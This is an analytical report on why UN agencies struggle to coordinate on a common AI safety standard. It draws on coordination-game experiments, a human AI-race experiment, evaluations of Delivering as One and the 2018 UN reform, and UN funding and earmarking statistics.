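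Leadership by example helped, but one leader was not enough. Each of the 38 firms had at least one player who immediately raised their effort by 20 hours or more. Firms with more such players tended to do better, although this relationship narrowly missed statistical significance. Players could see all four effort levels after each round. In related work, Brandts and Cooper found that showing players only the minimum effort made recovery much less likely, since nobody could see who was trying. This is an argument for publishing what each agency practises, not only whether the whole group complies.

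The nearest real counterpart to the bonus is a pooled fund that pays several organisations for joint work. Brandts and Cooper cite an encouraging case from business, in which Continental Airlines introduced a company-wide incentive for on-time arrival in the mid-1990s and its performance recovered. But Continental had a single management that could set the incentive for everyone.

### Danger thresholds that nobody can locate

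Fear of a common disaster might make a bonus unnecessary. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in groups of ten, without mentioning the climate. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips, the first ten costing €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each group member €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

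In other treatments, the size of the loss was uncertain (between €10 and €20), the threshold was uncertain (between 100 and 200 chips), or both were. A computerised spinning wheel chose the uncertain values after everyone had contributed.

| What was uncertain | Average group target | Average pledges, group total | Average contributions, group total | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
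| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold is known to be 150 chips and the group is contributing exactly that many, a player who withholds one chip saves €1 but loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, withholding a chip still saves €1 but raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The expected cost to the player is about €0.20, made up of €0.15 from the added risk and the lost €0.05. The expected cost to all ten players is about €2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again, because each player gains by withholding a chip while the group loses.

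Pledging in this experiment is like endorsing a standard, and contributing is like following it. Groups facing an unknown threshold pledged slightly more than groups that knew it but contributed about half as much, so anyone counting only pledges would have thought them more committed. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of players contributed at least what they had pledged. Two of these groups still failed, each because one member gave far less than promised.

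A little uncertainty may be harmless. With this experiment's payoffs, withholding a chip stops being worthwhile once the possible range is narrower than about 16 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) sets out the general theory, in which cooperation succeeds if uncertainty is below a certain level and fails if it is above it.

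Risk thresholds for AI are probably too uncertain to support coordination, because it is hard to say how capable a model must be before it becomes dangerous. If that uncertainty is the problem, more research on how bad an AI disaster would be may not help much. Agencies could instead create a threshold that is known exactly. For example, a donor might promise money that all ten agencies receive only if all ten adopt a standard, so each knows exactly what refusing would cost.

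### Choosing to join a group with sanctions

When players can gain by free-riding, they may need a system for punishing it, and independent bodies would have to accept such a system voluntarily. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) tested whether people would. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment in seven European laboratories with 1,008 participants, compared with 84 in the original.

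Participants played in groups of 12 for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, they chose between a community with sanctions and one without. They then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to their community's project, which multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. Everyone then received another 20 tokens. Members of the community with sanctions could spend one of these to deduct three tokens from another member or to give another member one.

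In the original experiment, only 37 per cent of participants chose the group with sanctions in the first round. They earned 39 tokens, against 44 for the others, partly because punishment cost both sides tokens. By the last round, 93 per cent had joined the group. Its members contributed 19 of their 20 tokens and earned 51, while the few people outside it earned 42.

The replication met all its preset criteria in five laboratories, but results were weaker in Oxford and Warsaw. Only 64 per cent of participants in Oxford ended up in the community with sanctions, and members of that community did not earn significantly more than those outside it in either city. In every laboratory, people who chose sanctions generally earned less in the early rounds, and in Valencia this lasted for about ten rounds. A trial period for an AI standard with penalties could easily end before the benefits appear.

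In this experiment, anyone who stayed out of the community with sanctions also lost access to its project. The result is therefore good evidence about standards whose benefits go only to members, such as a shared incident database that only contributors can search. It does not show that institutions would accept penalties if they could read the same reports without joining.

### Safety choices in a technology race

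The experiments so far mostly leave out the competition between companies developing AI. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 of the people they recruited online to play rival technology companies in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe development, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe development, which advanced them 1.5 steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

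A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Even at the 90 per cent maximum, players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, one Unsafe choice wins the whole prize at a 10 per cent risk of losing everything. This earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for always playing Safe and splitting the prize.

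The researchers predicted more safe play at a maximum of 90 per cent than at 60, but found no difference. Unsafe play was more common at a maximum of 10 per cent, a treatment they added later. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

The opponent's previous move did predict Unsafe choices. In the simpler statistical models, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high after the opponent had done so. The claim in the paper's title has weaker support. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often when both players had just chosen Safe, but this difference was statistically significant only in the model that also included players' first moves. None of these analyses was in the original plan. Because every treatment had the same competitive structure, the study also cannot show how much competition contributed to unsafe play.

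Players saw everything their opponent did, but Unsafe play was still common, so transparency alone may not be enough to prevent it in a race where the winner takes the whole prize. The pairs had no way to agree on a safety rule or penalise a breach, and Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing commitments and monitoring next.

### Simulated players and AI agents

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a computer model in which simulated players copy whichever strategies earn most. When copying was strong, the best strategy at a maximum risk of 10 per cent was always to choose Unsafe. At 60 per cent it was to start Unsafe and then imitate the opponent, and at 90 per cent it was to start Safe and then imitate. The model shows that the race can reward unsafe play, but it is poor evidence that people were following these strategies, because the version that best fitted the human data had very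 weak copying and frequent random changes of strategy.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of fifteen studies, describes language models as generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. But its table includes a battle of the sexes game in which GPT-4 and other models did worse than people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models are surprisingly poor at games that require coordination. Several of the studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are much less capable than the models of late 2026.

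Newer work puts AI agents in the same kind of game in which large human groups failed to coordinate. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), ten agents each choose an effort from 0 to 10 and receive twice the group's lowest effort, minus their own. Such tests are useful for people building teams of agents, but they are a poor guide to whether a food agency would adopt another agency's rule, because a language model in a game has no budget or mandate to protect.

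### From players to agencies

Brandts and Cooper could raise the bonus in some firms but not in others and compare the two, keeping the rest of the game the same, which no one can do with the UN system. This control makes the experiments fairly convincing about causes that depend on what people expect of each other, such as a visible record of past cooperation or a signal to move together. Agencies also have difficulty predicting one another, and their internal politics probably make it harder.

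However, the players in the coordination experiments all faced the same costs, unlike the food agency that would lose by adopting a human-approval rule even if every other agency had adopted it. Players could also try again within minutes. The stuck firms that recovered had up to ten rounds to do so, and ten rounds would take the heads of UN organisations five years at two meetings a year. A player who became convinced that the others would cooperate could act on it in the next round, whereas an agency head would still have to persuade a governing body.

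## Evaluations of United Nations coherence reforms

The UN has twice tried to get its organisations to work to a common plan in the countries where they operate, without giving anyone the power to order them to do so. In 2007 eight volunteer countries began a trial called Delivering as One. In 2018 the General Assembly extended many of the same ideas to every country with a UN country team, the group of UN organisations working there. Both reforms concerned development aid, but they required much the same of organisations as a common AI standard would. Each organisation had to change how it worked for the sake of a shared result, while its own board and donors continued to judge it separately.

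### Eight volunteer countries

In November 2006 a panel appointed by the Secretary-General recommended that the UN "deliver as one" in each country, with One Leader, One Programme, One Budget and, where appropriate, One Office. The leader would be the resident coordinator, who heads the country team. Member states did not endorse most of the panel's proposals. According to the consultants' full report, the United Nations' *Independent Evaluation of Delivering as One*, donor countries disagreed with countries of the global South, and each group was also divided internally. The reform therefore never had an agreed definition, and each pilot country chose which parts to adopt.

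The volunteers were Albania, Cape Verde, Mozambique, Pakistan, Rwanda, Tanzania, Uruguay and Viet Nam. In practice they added One Voice (common policy positions and joint communications) and One Fund (a pooled fund for joint work) to the panel's four elements.

The summary report, the United Nations' *Independent evaluation of lessons learned from "Delivering as one"* (2012), covers the years 2006 to 2011. Because the pilots had no common framework, the evaluators first had to work out what the reform was supposed to achieve. They drew up a theory of change, a chain of steps leading from a programme to its goal. A single leader, programme, budget and office would reduce duplication, fragmentation and competition for funds, and help the organisations plan more strategically. Governments would then have more say over UN programmes and get better support from the UN, and everyone would spend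 less time and money dealing with one another. As a result, the countries would be better able to reach their development goals.

The evaluators visited all eight countries. They also used evaluations that seven of the countries had led, after assessing how independent and credible these were. Each coordinator's office and country team completed a survey on funding and business practices. But hardly anyone had recorded how things stood before the reform. The UN introduced a method for measuring transaction costs only in October 2010, nearly four years into the trial, and few teams used it. The evaluators therefore had to rely largely on people's impressions to judge whether the reform had lowered transaction costs, which was one of its main promises.

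They rated each step on a five-point scale from "very strong" to "very little", and gave nothing either of the two extreme ratings.

| What the evaluators rated | Strong | Moderate | Little or weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements of the reform | One Voice | One Programme, One Leader, One Budget, One Fund | One Office |
| Immediate outcomes | – | Less competition for funds, more strategic planning | Less duplication, less fragmentation |
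| Later outcomes | National ownership | Better UN support | Lower transaction costs |
| Final objective | – | – | Countries better able to reach their goals |
| Overall criteria | Relevance | Effectiveness, sustainability | Efficiency |

"Moderate" meant that positive factors somewhat outweighed negative ones, and "little" meant the reverse. The ratings therefore reflect the balance of these factors more than the amount of change. A low rating for the final objective was also nearly inevitable, since development goals can take decades to reach and the UN is only one of many influences on them.

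Of the reform elements, One Voice did best, and it required the least change from each organisation. Organisations could sign a joint statement on gender equality without changing their accounting systems, and the statement gave all of them more visibility. Even so, some resisted putting two logos on their publications because they feared diluting their own message.

One Office did worst because it depended on rules that country staff could not change. Teams shared some procurement, recruitment and computer services, but their headquarters had incompatible financial and personnel systems. Every team reported savings, but these were modest and took a lot of staff time to achieve. Overall, the United Nations evaluation concluded that Delivering as One had substantially increased the staff and money required. Governments and donors, however, felt that dealing with the UN had become cheaper.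 The reform may partly have moved the work of coordination from the UN's partners to its own staff. Similarly, a shared AI incident report could save a government from reading ten different forms but require ten agencies to each fill in an extra one.

Duplication and fragmentation persisted for similar reasons. Joint activities remained small compared with what each organisation did alone, and each organisation's board still required its own reports. Some joint programmes had so many partners and intended results that they became fragmented themselves. Many in the first round were existing projects that teams had fitted into the new plan. In several countries, organisations later began planning together but carrying out their parts separately, which the evaluators considered more promising.

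### What the One Fund could buy

Fifteen donors committed $585 million to the One Fund and a related facility, the Expanded Funding Window, between 2008 and 2011. Canada, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and the United Kingdom committed 83 per cent of this. The money added to other funding, and donors attached fewer conditions to it than usual. Each organisation's share depended on its agreed role in the One Programme, its funding needs and how well its programmes performed.

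The United Nations evaluation describes this additional money as crucial in motivating more organisations to work together. An organisation that stayed outside the common plan kept its freedom but could not claim any of the money. In terms of the earlier ten-agency example, the fund offset some of the cost of joining and reserved a benefit for those who joined. It also brought in organisations without an office in the country, although these received only 4 per cent of resources across the pilots, compared with 67 per cent for UN funds and programmes and 29 per cent for specialised agencies.

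Money probably also attracted some organisations that had little to contribute, which may help explain the overcrowded joint programmes. The fund's dependence on five donors was a serious weakness. By the end of 2011, key donors had indicated that they would reduce or stop their contributions. In Brandts and Cooper's laboratory experiment, half of the firms that had improved with a higher bonus kept or regained full effort after the bonus ended. The evaluators stopped collecting findings in December 2011, too early to see whether the pilots would do as well once contributions fell.

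The evidence that money caused the cooperation is suggestive but not strong. It comes largely from participants, who had an interest in the funding continuing. The size of the fund differed a lot between pilots, so evaluators could have checked whether there was more cooperation where there was more money, but comparing only eight very different countries would not have settled much.

### A coordinator without authority

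The pilots gave the resident coordinator a more prominent role but no power over the other members of the country team. Members assessed the coordinator's performance, but not the other way round. The coordinator also represented the UN Development Programme (UNDP), which competed with the other organisations for donors' money. UNDP appointed country directors to separate the two roles, but team members still doubted that the separation worked.

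In 2008 the UN adopted a management and accountability system that tried to balance a staff member's duty to answer to their own organisation (vertical accountability) with the duty of bodies working together to answer to one another for a shared result (horizontal accountability). The evaluators of the pilots found that vertical accountability still prevailed. Staff had few incentives in their appraisals or careers to put effort into the common programme, so a UNICEF representative, for example, had good reason to put UNICEF's targets first.

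Principal-agent theory would predict this. Some country teams agreed on voluntary codes of conduct to manage the conflict, but a code could not change who decided on budgets and promotions. The evaluators suggested that "Delivering as if one" would have been a more accurate name. They thought country teams were close to the limit of what they could achieve locally, and that governing bodies would have to change their own accountability rules before a coordinator could take full responsibility for shared money or results.

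The evaluators nevertheless recommended keeping adoption voluntary, because they believed that choosing the reform had made governments more committed to it. By 2014, more than 40 country teams had adopted the reform.

### From a trial to a reform for every country

In May 2018 the General Assembly approved much broader reforms. Coordinators became separate from UNDP and began reporting to the Secretary-General. Each country team had to agree on a Cooperation Framework with the host government. The Assembly called this framework "the most important instrument" for planning and carrying out UN development work in the country. Under a new Management and Accountability Framework, the head of each UN organisation in a country answered to the coordinator for contributions to the common plan, as well as to their own organisation.

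The new structures started on 1 January 2019, while officials were still writing the procedures. By early 2025, 124 country teams had begun carrying out a Cooperation Framework.

The UNSDG System-Wide Evaluation Office (2025) assessed the results in *System-wide evaluation on progress towards a "new generation of United Nations country teams"*. The evaluation covered the 37 UN bodies in the UN Sustainable Development Group (UNSDG). The evaluators selected 21 countries in a range of situations, consulted 505 people in interviews and focus groups, reviewed more than 1,000 documents and reanalysed several annual surveys. They chose to cover more countries in less depth than the 2012 team, which had studied eight.

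The evaluation was not flattering, even though the heads of UNSDG bodies had asked for it and UN staff were the largest group of informants. Staff who admit that their own organisation treated the common plan as paperwork are fairly credible, although they may be too quick to blame the official guidance or one another.

### How to follow a common plan without changing anything

Under the reform, organisations had to "derive" their country programmes from the Cooperation Framework. The guidance allowed them to use the framework as their own programme, copy its outcomes word for word into a separate programme, or, in exceptional cases, copy the outcomes and add a few of their own. An outcome is a broad result that the UN hopes to contribute to, and a typical framework has three to six.

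These outcomes excluded very little. The System-Wide Evaluation Office quotes one under which everyone in the country would be more resilient to economic, climatic, disaster and health risks by 2028, helped by better social services, social protection, living conditions, governance and peace. An organisation that vaccinates children and one that trains judges could both copy this outcome without changing any of their projects. The guidance did not require organisations to match the more detailed plans beneath the outcomes.

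In a 2024 survey, 89 per cent of country team members said that their programmes derived from the framework. In another survey, coordinators' offices answered on behalf of each organisation and put the figure at 79 per cent. According to the offices, only 39 per cent had used one of the three official methods, while another 40 per cent had derived their programmes from the framework but worded the outcomes differently. Even the 39 per cent is doubtful, because it includes 7 per cent that had reportedly used the framework as their own programme, and the evaluators found no organisation that had done so. The offices did not always have the programmes on file, so some may have answered without reading them.

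Copying a framework's outcomes is a poor test of its influence. An organisation could copy every outcome without changing its work, or rethink its work completely and fail the test because it used its own words. The evaluators found that programmes were broadly in line with the frameworks but saw little evidence that the frameworks had significantly affected the programmes' substance. They concluded that programmes rarely started from the common plan, not that they were bad or ignored national needs.

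Organisations' programmes often shaped the framework that was supposed to guide them. Many organisations began or even finished drafting their programmes before the framework was ready, then pressed for outcomes broad enough to cover those programmes. One coordinator said organisations wanted a framework in which anything "wanted, needed or funded could fit in". UNDP, UNICEF, WFP and the UN Population Fund, which together accounted for 48 per cent of UN development spending in 2022, also had to submit their programmes to their boards by fixed dates. Some of them delayed their submissions to wait for the framework, but the evaluators more often heard that they had pressed the country team to finish it sooner.

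In terms of the four degrees of adoption, many organisations had endorsed the common plan and written its outcomes into their own documents, but few had changed their practice because of it. An AI standard could fail in the same way. If it requires only that AI be "safe, fair and subject to human oversight", nearly every existing project will already comply on paper. An agency could not comply just by copying the standard's wording into its documents if the standard required a particular test for every tool that screens aid applicants and banned tools that fail. Agencies would probably fight harder over wording this precise, which is a reason to expect vague standards wherever everyone has to agree.

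### Why nobody enforced it

Before seeking final approval, an organisation was supposed to obtain the coordinator's written confirmation that its programme derived from the framework. This requirement did not clearly give the coordinator a veto, because the accountability framework called for formal feedback from coordinators but barred them from carrying out a "technical review", without explaining the difference.

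In rare cases, coordinators temporarily withheld the letter. Others told the System-Wide Evaluation Office that they felt compelled to sign because a refusal could damage relationships they needed for the rest of their work. One pointed out that the organisations' regional directors influenced coordinators' performance assessments. When coordinators tried to explain what meaningful derivation would involve, organisations in one country complained of overreach and insisted that only their headquarters could issue such guidance. Many coordinators preferred to sign without an argument and save their efforts for later joint work. This was probably sensible, but the signature then provided little information about the programme. Those who check work against an AI standard should not depend on the goodwill of the people doing that work.

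The evaluators called the dual accountability of country team members "largely theoretical" and found that nobody could enforce the accountability framework. The framework did not clearly oblige organisations to share their workplans or funding data with the coordinator, so the coordinator might not know what they were doing. Organisations still rewarded staff for raising money and visibility for their own employer, and staff often saw joint work as an extra task.

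The General Assembly had called for the reform but left each organisation's governing board in place. These boards tended to care most about their own organisation's mandate, visibility and results, even though their members included governments that had supported the reform in the Assembly. The evaluators examined 30 organisations' strategic plans and found that 14 covered the reform thoroughly, 9 mentioned it without explaining what the organisation would do, and 7 contained little or nothing about it.

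The staffing reviews also show how little authority the common plan had. Each country team was supposed to examine whether it had the right organisations and skills to carry out its framework. Seventeen of the 21 teams wrote a review, and these generally concluded that no adjustment was necessary. Country staff had to judge whether their own offices should stay, while their regional offices and headquarters made the real decisions at other times. Only the reviews in Mali and Iraq were thorough throughout. The UN was closing or preparing to close a large mission in each country, so the organisations there had to plan for a change.

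### Why small organisations were keener

Smaller organisations and those without a local office generally supported the reform more strongly than large ones did. Signing the framework gave them a place in the country team, access to the government and a chance of funding. Large organisations already had their own offices, donors and contacts in ministries, so the common plan offered them less and took up more of their time.

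The System-Wide Evaluation Office heard mixed views of this wider membership. Governments could draw on more expertise, but some organisations promised services and then could not afford to deliver them. These organisations complained that coordinators had invited them to join without helping them find money.

Support for the reform also differed considerably from compliance with its formal rules. UNDP, one of the largest organisations, had copied the framework's outcomes into 89 per cent of its country programmes, sometimes adding its own. Coordinators' offices reported that 46 per cent of the ITU's country work did not derive from the framework at all. Large organisations with formal country programmes had the staff to complete the paperwork and were required to do so, while many smaller ones had no country programme document to put the outcomes in.

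Resource dependence theory explains the enthusiasm of small organisations quite well. It also suggests that the first agencies to sign up to an AI standard may be those with the most to gain from taking part in joint decisions. If so, their signatures would not show that a large agency with its own AI team would accept the same rules, and counting signatories would overstate the standard's success.

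### What the 2018 reform improved

The clearest improvement was in joint analysis. Before writing a framework, a country team jointly studies the country's needs in a Common Country Analysis. Informants broadly agreed that these studies had improved and gave organisations a common starting point. Where an analysis identified particular places or groups, the resulting plans tended to be more focused. Some organisations used the joint analysis in place of their own.

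Joint analysis is easier than joint action because an organisation can benefit from a good study without giving up control of its budget. AI agencies might similarly start by pooling evidence about which systems fail before trying to agree on which to prohibit. But organisations can end up analysing instead of deciding. One coordinator counted more than 50 meetings for a single study, and several organisations continued to produce their own analyses.

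Governments and UN staff also valued the independent coordinators, who could reach senior ministers and bring donors together. The System-Wide Evaluation Office reports that when cooperation improved, people often credited the coordinator's leadership more than the official procedures. Some teams did better by departing from the procedures, either by writing the framework and the individual programmes at the same time or by showing one another their drafts early enough to change them.

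Access to organisations outside the country also improved. The share of governments reporting that they could easily obtain expertise from UN regional offices rose from 56 per cent in 2021 to 74 per cent in 2024. This is encouraging, though the figures reflect governments' opinions. The formal regional coordination bodies do not seem to have contributed much to the improvement, since country teams felt that these bodies gave them less support in 2023 than in the two previous years.

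Some people feared that closer work with governments, with its focus on national priorities, could hinder work on international norms such as human rights, according to a summary of the findings that the United Nations (2025) published in May. In at least two of the 21 countries, coordinators reported that the government had said it did not need certain UN bodies with mandates for such work. A UN body that wanted to test a government's own AI system for discrimination might meet the same response.

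*What now for the UN?*, an opinion piece in Devex, took the evaluation as confirmation that UN coordination is mostly "performative". The UNSDG's *Getting Better at Getting Better* gave more weight to improvements in the quality and coherence of country teams. "Performative" seems fair for the derivation rules and most of the staffing reviews, but it is too harsh for the joint analysis, which people found useful even when the rest of the process changed little.

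### Comparing the two reforms

| | Delivering as One | Reform of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Eight volunteers | All country teams |
| Coordinator | Also represented UNDP | Independent of UNDP |
| Common money | One Fund in the pilots, with a few large donors | Pooled funds in some countries, usually small |
| Duty to the coordinator | Weak, with voluntary codes of conduct in some pilots | Formal dual accountability, but not enforceable |
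| Clearest success | Common communications and national ownership | Joint analysis and respected coordinators |
| Persistent problem | Each organisation answered to its own board | Each organisation answered to its own board |

The evaluators of the pilots had objected that the coordinator's link to UNDP created a conflict of interest and that the coordinator had no authority over the team. The 2018 reform removed the link but did not give the coordinator that authority. Afterwards, people appreciated the coordinators' impartiality, but organisations kept following their own plans. This is about what one would expect if impartiality helps a coordinator bring people together but does not get them to change their priorities. An international AI body might likewise earn everyone's trust and still be unable to persuade a large agency to delay a product or a programme.

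Money also seems to have played a similar role in both cases. The pilots had a substantial common fund, and people said that it motivated joint work. The later reform relied much more on written guidance, which the System-Wide Evaluation Office concluded was necessary but not sufficient. Pooled funds encouraged cooperation where they existed, but many informants thought the funds were too small to justify the effort of applying. Most donors continued to negotiate with individual organisations, and earmarked grants made a shared plan harder to carry out.

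Neither the voluntary pilots nor the compulsory 2018 reform reduced duplication, so the comparison does not show that the voluntary approach worked and the compulsory one failed. The pilot governments had also wanted the reform, which probably made everything easier. The 2018 reform was only partly compulsory, because each country team had to produce a framework but nobody could make its members use it.

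### What is missing without a comparison group

Neither evaluation compared reformed country teams with similar unreformed ones. This matters most for claims about results. If UN organisations in Rwanda cooperated better in 2011 than in 2006, Delivering as One might have caused the improvement, but so might an unusually demanding government, new donor policies or the wider reforms that many UN organisations were making at the time. The United Nations evaluation acknowledges that it was extremely difficult to show that the pilots' results differed significantly from those of earlier, ordinary programmes.

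Failures are also hard to interpret without a comparison group. Even if duplication persisted under Delivering as One, it could have grown worse in other countries as budgets and donors' priorities changed. The reform would then have helped, but an evaluation of the pilots alone would not show it.

The pilot countries volunteered, which adds to the problem because a government keen on coordination could have improved matters even without the reform. The evaluators might have compared the pilots with countries that later adopted the approach on their own, whose governments were presumably keen as well, but their mandate excluded those countries. Without measurements from before 2007, even that comparison would have been weak.

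The 2018 reform offered a better opportunity because country teams started their first Cooperation Frameworks at different times. Fourteen began in 2020, 27 in 2021, and the rest over the following four years. Teams generally started when their previous plan expired, which probably had little to do with how well they cooperated, so researchers could have compared early starters with teams still working under an old plan. They would have needed a regular measure of cooperation, such as the share of spending on joint projects. The comparison would not have shown the effect of independent coordinators, who took up their new role everywhere in 2019, and the pandemic would have complicated results from the early years.

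Some of the findings do not depend on a comparison group. Anyone can see from the derivation rules that copying a very broad sentence does not restrict a programme. The evaluators could also establish who approved budgets, who appraised staff and when boards took their decisions. The explanation of why the common plan was weak is therefore more convincing than any estimate of how much difference the reform made. The belief that joint analysis has improved is a judgement about quality, not a measurement, and it depends mainly on how people remember the earlier studies. It is probably right, given how widely they agreed.

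### UN80

In March 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres launched the UN80 Initiative, a wider reform that includes possible changes to the UN's structure. Falling budgets made it more urgent. A merger could put two organisations under a single head who can impose one AI policy on both, which neither earlier reform attempted. This would turn a problem of horizontal accountability into one of vertical accountability. But governments must agree to a merger, including those that value the separate organisations, so consent would still be hard to get, and would be needed earlier. Most UN bodies would also remain separate after any one merger.

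The UNSDG replied to the evaluation in its *Management Response* (2025), dated 1 December, and linked much of the follow-up to UN80. It agreed to replace the staffing reviews with a regular survey of each country team's capacities. It also agreed to replace the coordinator's confirmation letter but had not decided what to use instead. A working group under the Deputy Secretary-General would make recommendations on the UN's presence in countries, but each organisation would make the final decision about its own offices.

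The individual organisations were more cautious when a proposal affected their own staff or money. The evaluators had recommended that coordinators contribute fully to the performance appraisals of country team members. Sixteen organisations accepted this, 14 accepted it in part, including UNDP, UNICEF and WHO, and four refused. Seventeen accepted a proposal to share workplans and fundraising plans with the country team, including WHO, while 16 accepted it in part, including UNDP, UNICEF and WFP, and one refused.

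UN80 was still under way in late 2026. Many of the deadlines in the UNSDG's response, including those for new models of country presence and a review of regional support, fell at the end of the year, so it is too early to tell whether the reforms will change how country teams work.

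## Statistical and survey evidence on how funding shapes cooperation

The evaluators of both UN reforms thought donors' habits made joint work harder. Funding statistics show how little money UN organisations can spend on a common rule without asking a donor, and surveys show how governments and UN staff see the competition for the remaining money.

### Who controls the money

In 2023 UN organisations received $45.6 billion for development and humanitarian work, 16 per cent less than in 2022. The breakdown below comes from the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report, *Implementation of General Assembly resolution 79/226 on the quadrennial comprehensive policy review*. Approximate figures are calculated from the report's totals.

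| Type of funding | Amount in 2023 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Core | about $8.6 billion | 18.8% |
| Tied to a particular project or programme | $25.9 billion | about 57% |
| Pooled funds shared by several organisations | $2.8 billion | 6.2% |
| Thematic funds of a single organisation | $1.0 billion | 2.3% |
| Other earmarked money | about $7.3 billion | about 16% |

Core funding here includes assessed contributions, which states owe as members. Excluding these, core funding was only 12.7 per cent of voluntary contributions. Other publications put the earmarked share at about 60 per cent instead of 81 because they divide by the revenue of the whole UN system, including peacekeeping, which states pay for mainly through assessments.

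Pooled funds, the part of this money that most directly rewards organisations for working together, have been shrinking. Contributions fell from $3.3 billion to $2.8 billion in a year, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Navigating Unprecedented Times* (2025). Pooled funds for development, as opposed to humanitarian aid, had shrunk by 34 per cent since their peak in 2021.

Core funding has since dropped much further. *Cut to the Quick* (Hendra, 2026) reports a 27 per cent fall in 2025, the largest on record. UNDP spent more than $4.9 billion on programmes that year, its most in over a decade, but its core contributions fell to $442 million, or 9 per cent of the total. A senior UNDP official told the executive board that the share had never before been below 10 per cent, according to a United Nations transcript.

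The political scientist Erin Graham argues that earmarking moves decisions out of governing bodies, where all members have a say, and into contracts between managers and individual donors. In line with this argument, Hendra cites a study by two research institutes, Cepei and IDOS, which found that only 12 per cent of funding was voluntary core money overseen by the boards. A board can therefore vote for an AI standard but have very little money to carry it out.

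### A promise of more flexible money

In 2019, governments agreed a Funding Compact with the UN's development organisations, promising more flexible money in return for greater transparency and efficiency. They updated it in 2024. Its main target is for core funding to make up 30 per cent of voluntary contributions by 2027. At 2023 funding levels, donors would have had to shift roughly $7 billion a year from earmarked to core funding to meet that target.

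Of the 27 governments that gave at least $10 million in voluntary core funding in 2023, only seven met the 30 per cent target themselves. The number giving that much was up from 20 a year earlier, and the compact aims for 40 by 2027. Progress on pooled money is slower. The Joint SDG Fund, which pays UN organisations for joint programmes, received signed commitments of just over $100 million in 2024, against a target of at least $350 million a year.

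Donors' desire for influence explains earmarking more convincingly than their budget rules do. Governments told the UN that they could not promise money for several years ahead because they have to get their budgets approved annually, but they could still give unrestricted money one year at a time. The Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation's *The UN Funding Crisis* (2026) summarises a June 2026 event where panellists pointed to donors' reluctance to give up the power that comes with controlling the money. Donors face something close to a prisoner's dilemma, because a donor that earmarks keeps this power for itself, while the benefits of flexible funding go to everyone who deals with the agency.

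The compact is a common standard among governments with no central authority over them, and most have done little more than endorse it. Hendra proposes a code of conduct for donors and a league table comparing each donor's record with its commitments. The UN80 Initiative's *Progress and Next Steps* (2026) also found gaps in how governments and the UN review the compact. A league table would make free-riding visible, which may embarrass some governments, but a donor under pressure to cut aid could probably tolerate a low ranking.

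### What a safety standard costs an agency

Suppose an agency has $100 million a year, of which donors have earmarked $80 million. An AI safety standard that costs $1 million a year would take 1 per cent of its total budget. If the agency has to pay from core funds, however, the standard would take 5 per cent of the $20 million it controls.

The standard takes a larger share of core funding as that funding falls. If the agency's core funding dropped by 27 per cent, as core funding did across the UN system in 2025, the agency would control $14.6 million and the standard would take almost 7 per cent of it. At UNDP's current ratio of core funding to total contributions, a standard costing 1 per cent of all contributions would use about 11 per cent of core funding.

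Core money also pays for much of an agency's policy work, oversight and evaluation, so spending it on the standard would leave less for the auditors who might check the standard's use. An agency head who refuses to spend the $1 million may believe in AI safety but think losing several auditors would be worse than going without the standard.

Donors could remove most of this burden by allowing the agency to charge each project its share. Grants would then cover $800,000 and core funds $200,000, or 1 per cent of each. The agency could most easily charge for tests of an AI tool that a particular project uses. Charging for the staff who write the rules and maintain the tests would be harder, because their work is not specific to any one project.

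### What earmarking does to performance

According to the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation, a systematic review by the German Institute for Development Evaluation and Sweden's Expert Group for Aid Studies found that core-funded projects consistently outperformed earmarked ones. Angela Heucher presented the results at the June 2026 event. At the World Bank, earmarked projects cost about 1.5 times as much as core-funded ones, largely because of supervision.

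Earmarking may not have caused all of this difference, since donors may earmark money for places and problems that are expensive to work on anyway. Mirko Heinzel, Ben Cormier and Bernhard Reinsberg tried to allow for this in a 2023 study of projects at the World Bank and several other development organisations. They used instrumental variables, a statistical method, to separate the effect of earmarking from the effect of donors' choice of projects. They still found that earmarking made projects perform worse, which they attributed to the extra administrative work.

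Heucher noted that softly earmarked funding can keep some of the advantages of core funding if organisations manage it well. A grant for "responsible use of technology" could pay for a common AI test, but a grant for one chatbot in one country probably could not.

Richard Clark's *Pool or Duel?* (2021) studies cooperation between international economic organisations directly, rather than project performance. It argues that these organisations are more likely to pool their resources when the states that lead them are geopolitically aligned. UN agencies fit this explanation rather badly. In 2023, the United States was the top donor to nine of the ten largest agencies and Germany was the second-largest donor to nine, but the agencies still competed for money. Having the same donors is evidently not enough to produce cooperation if each donor pays each agency separately.

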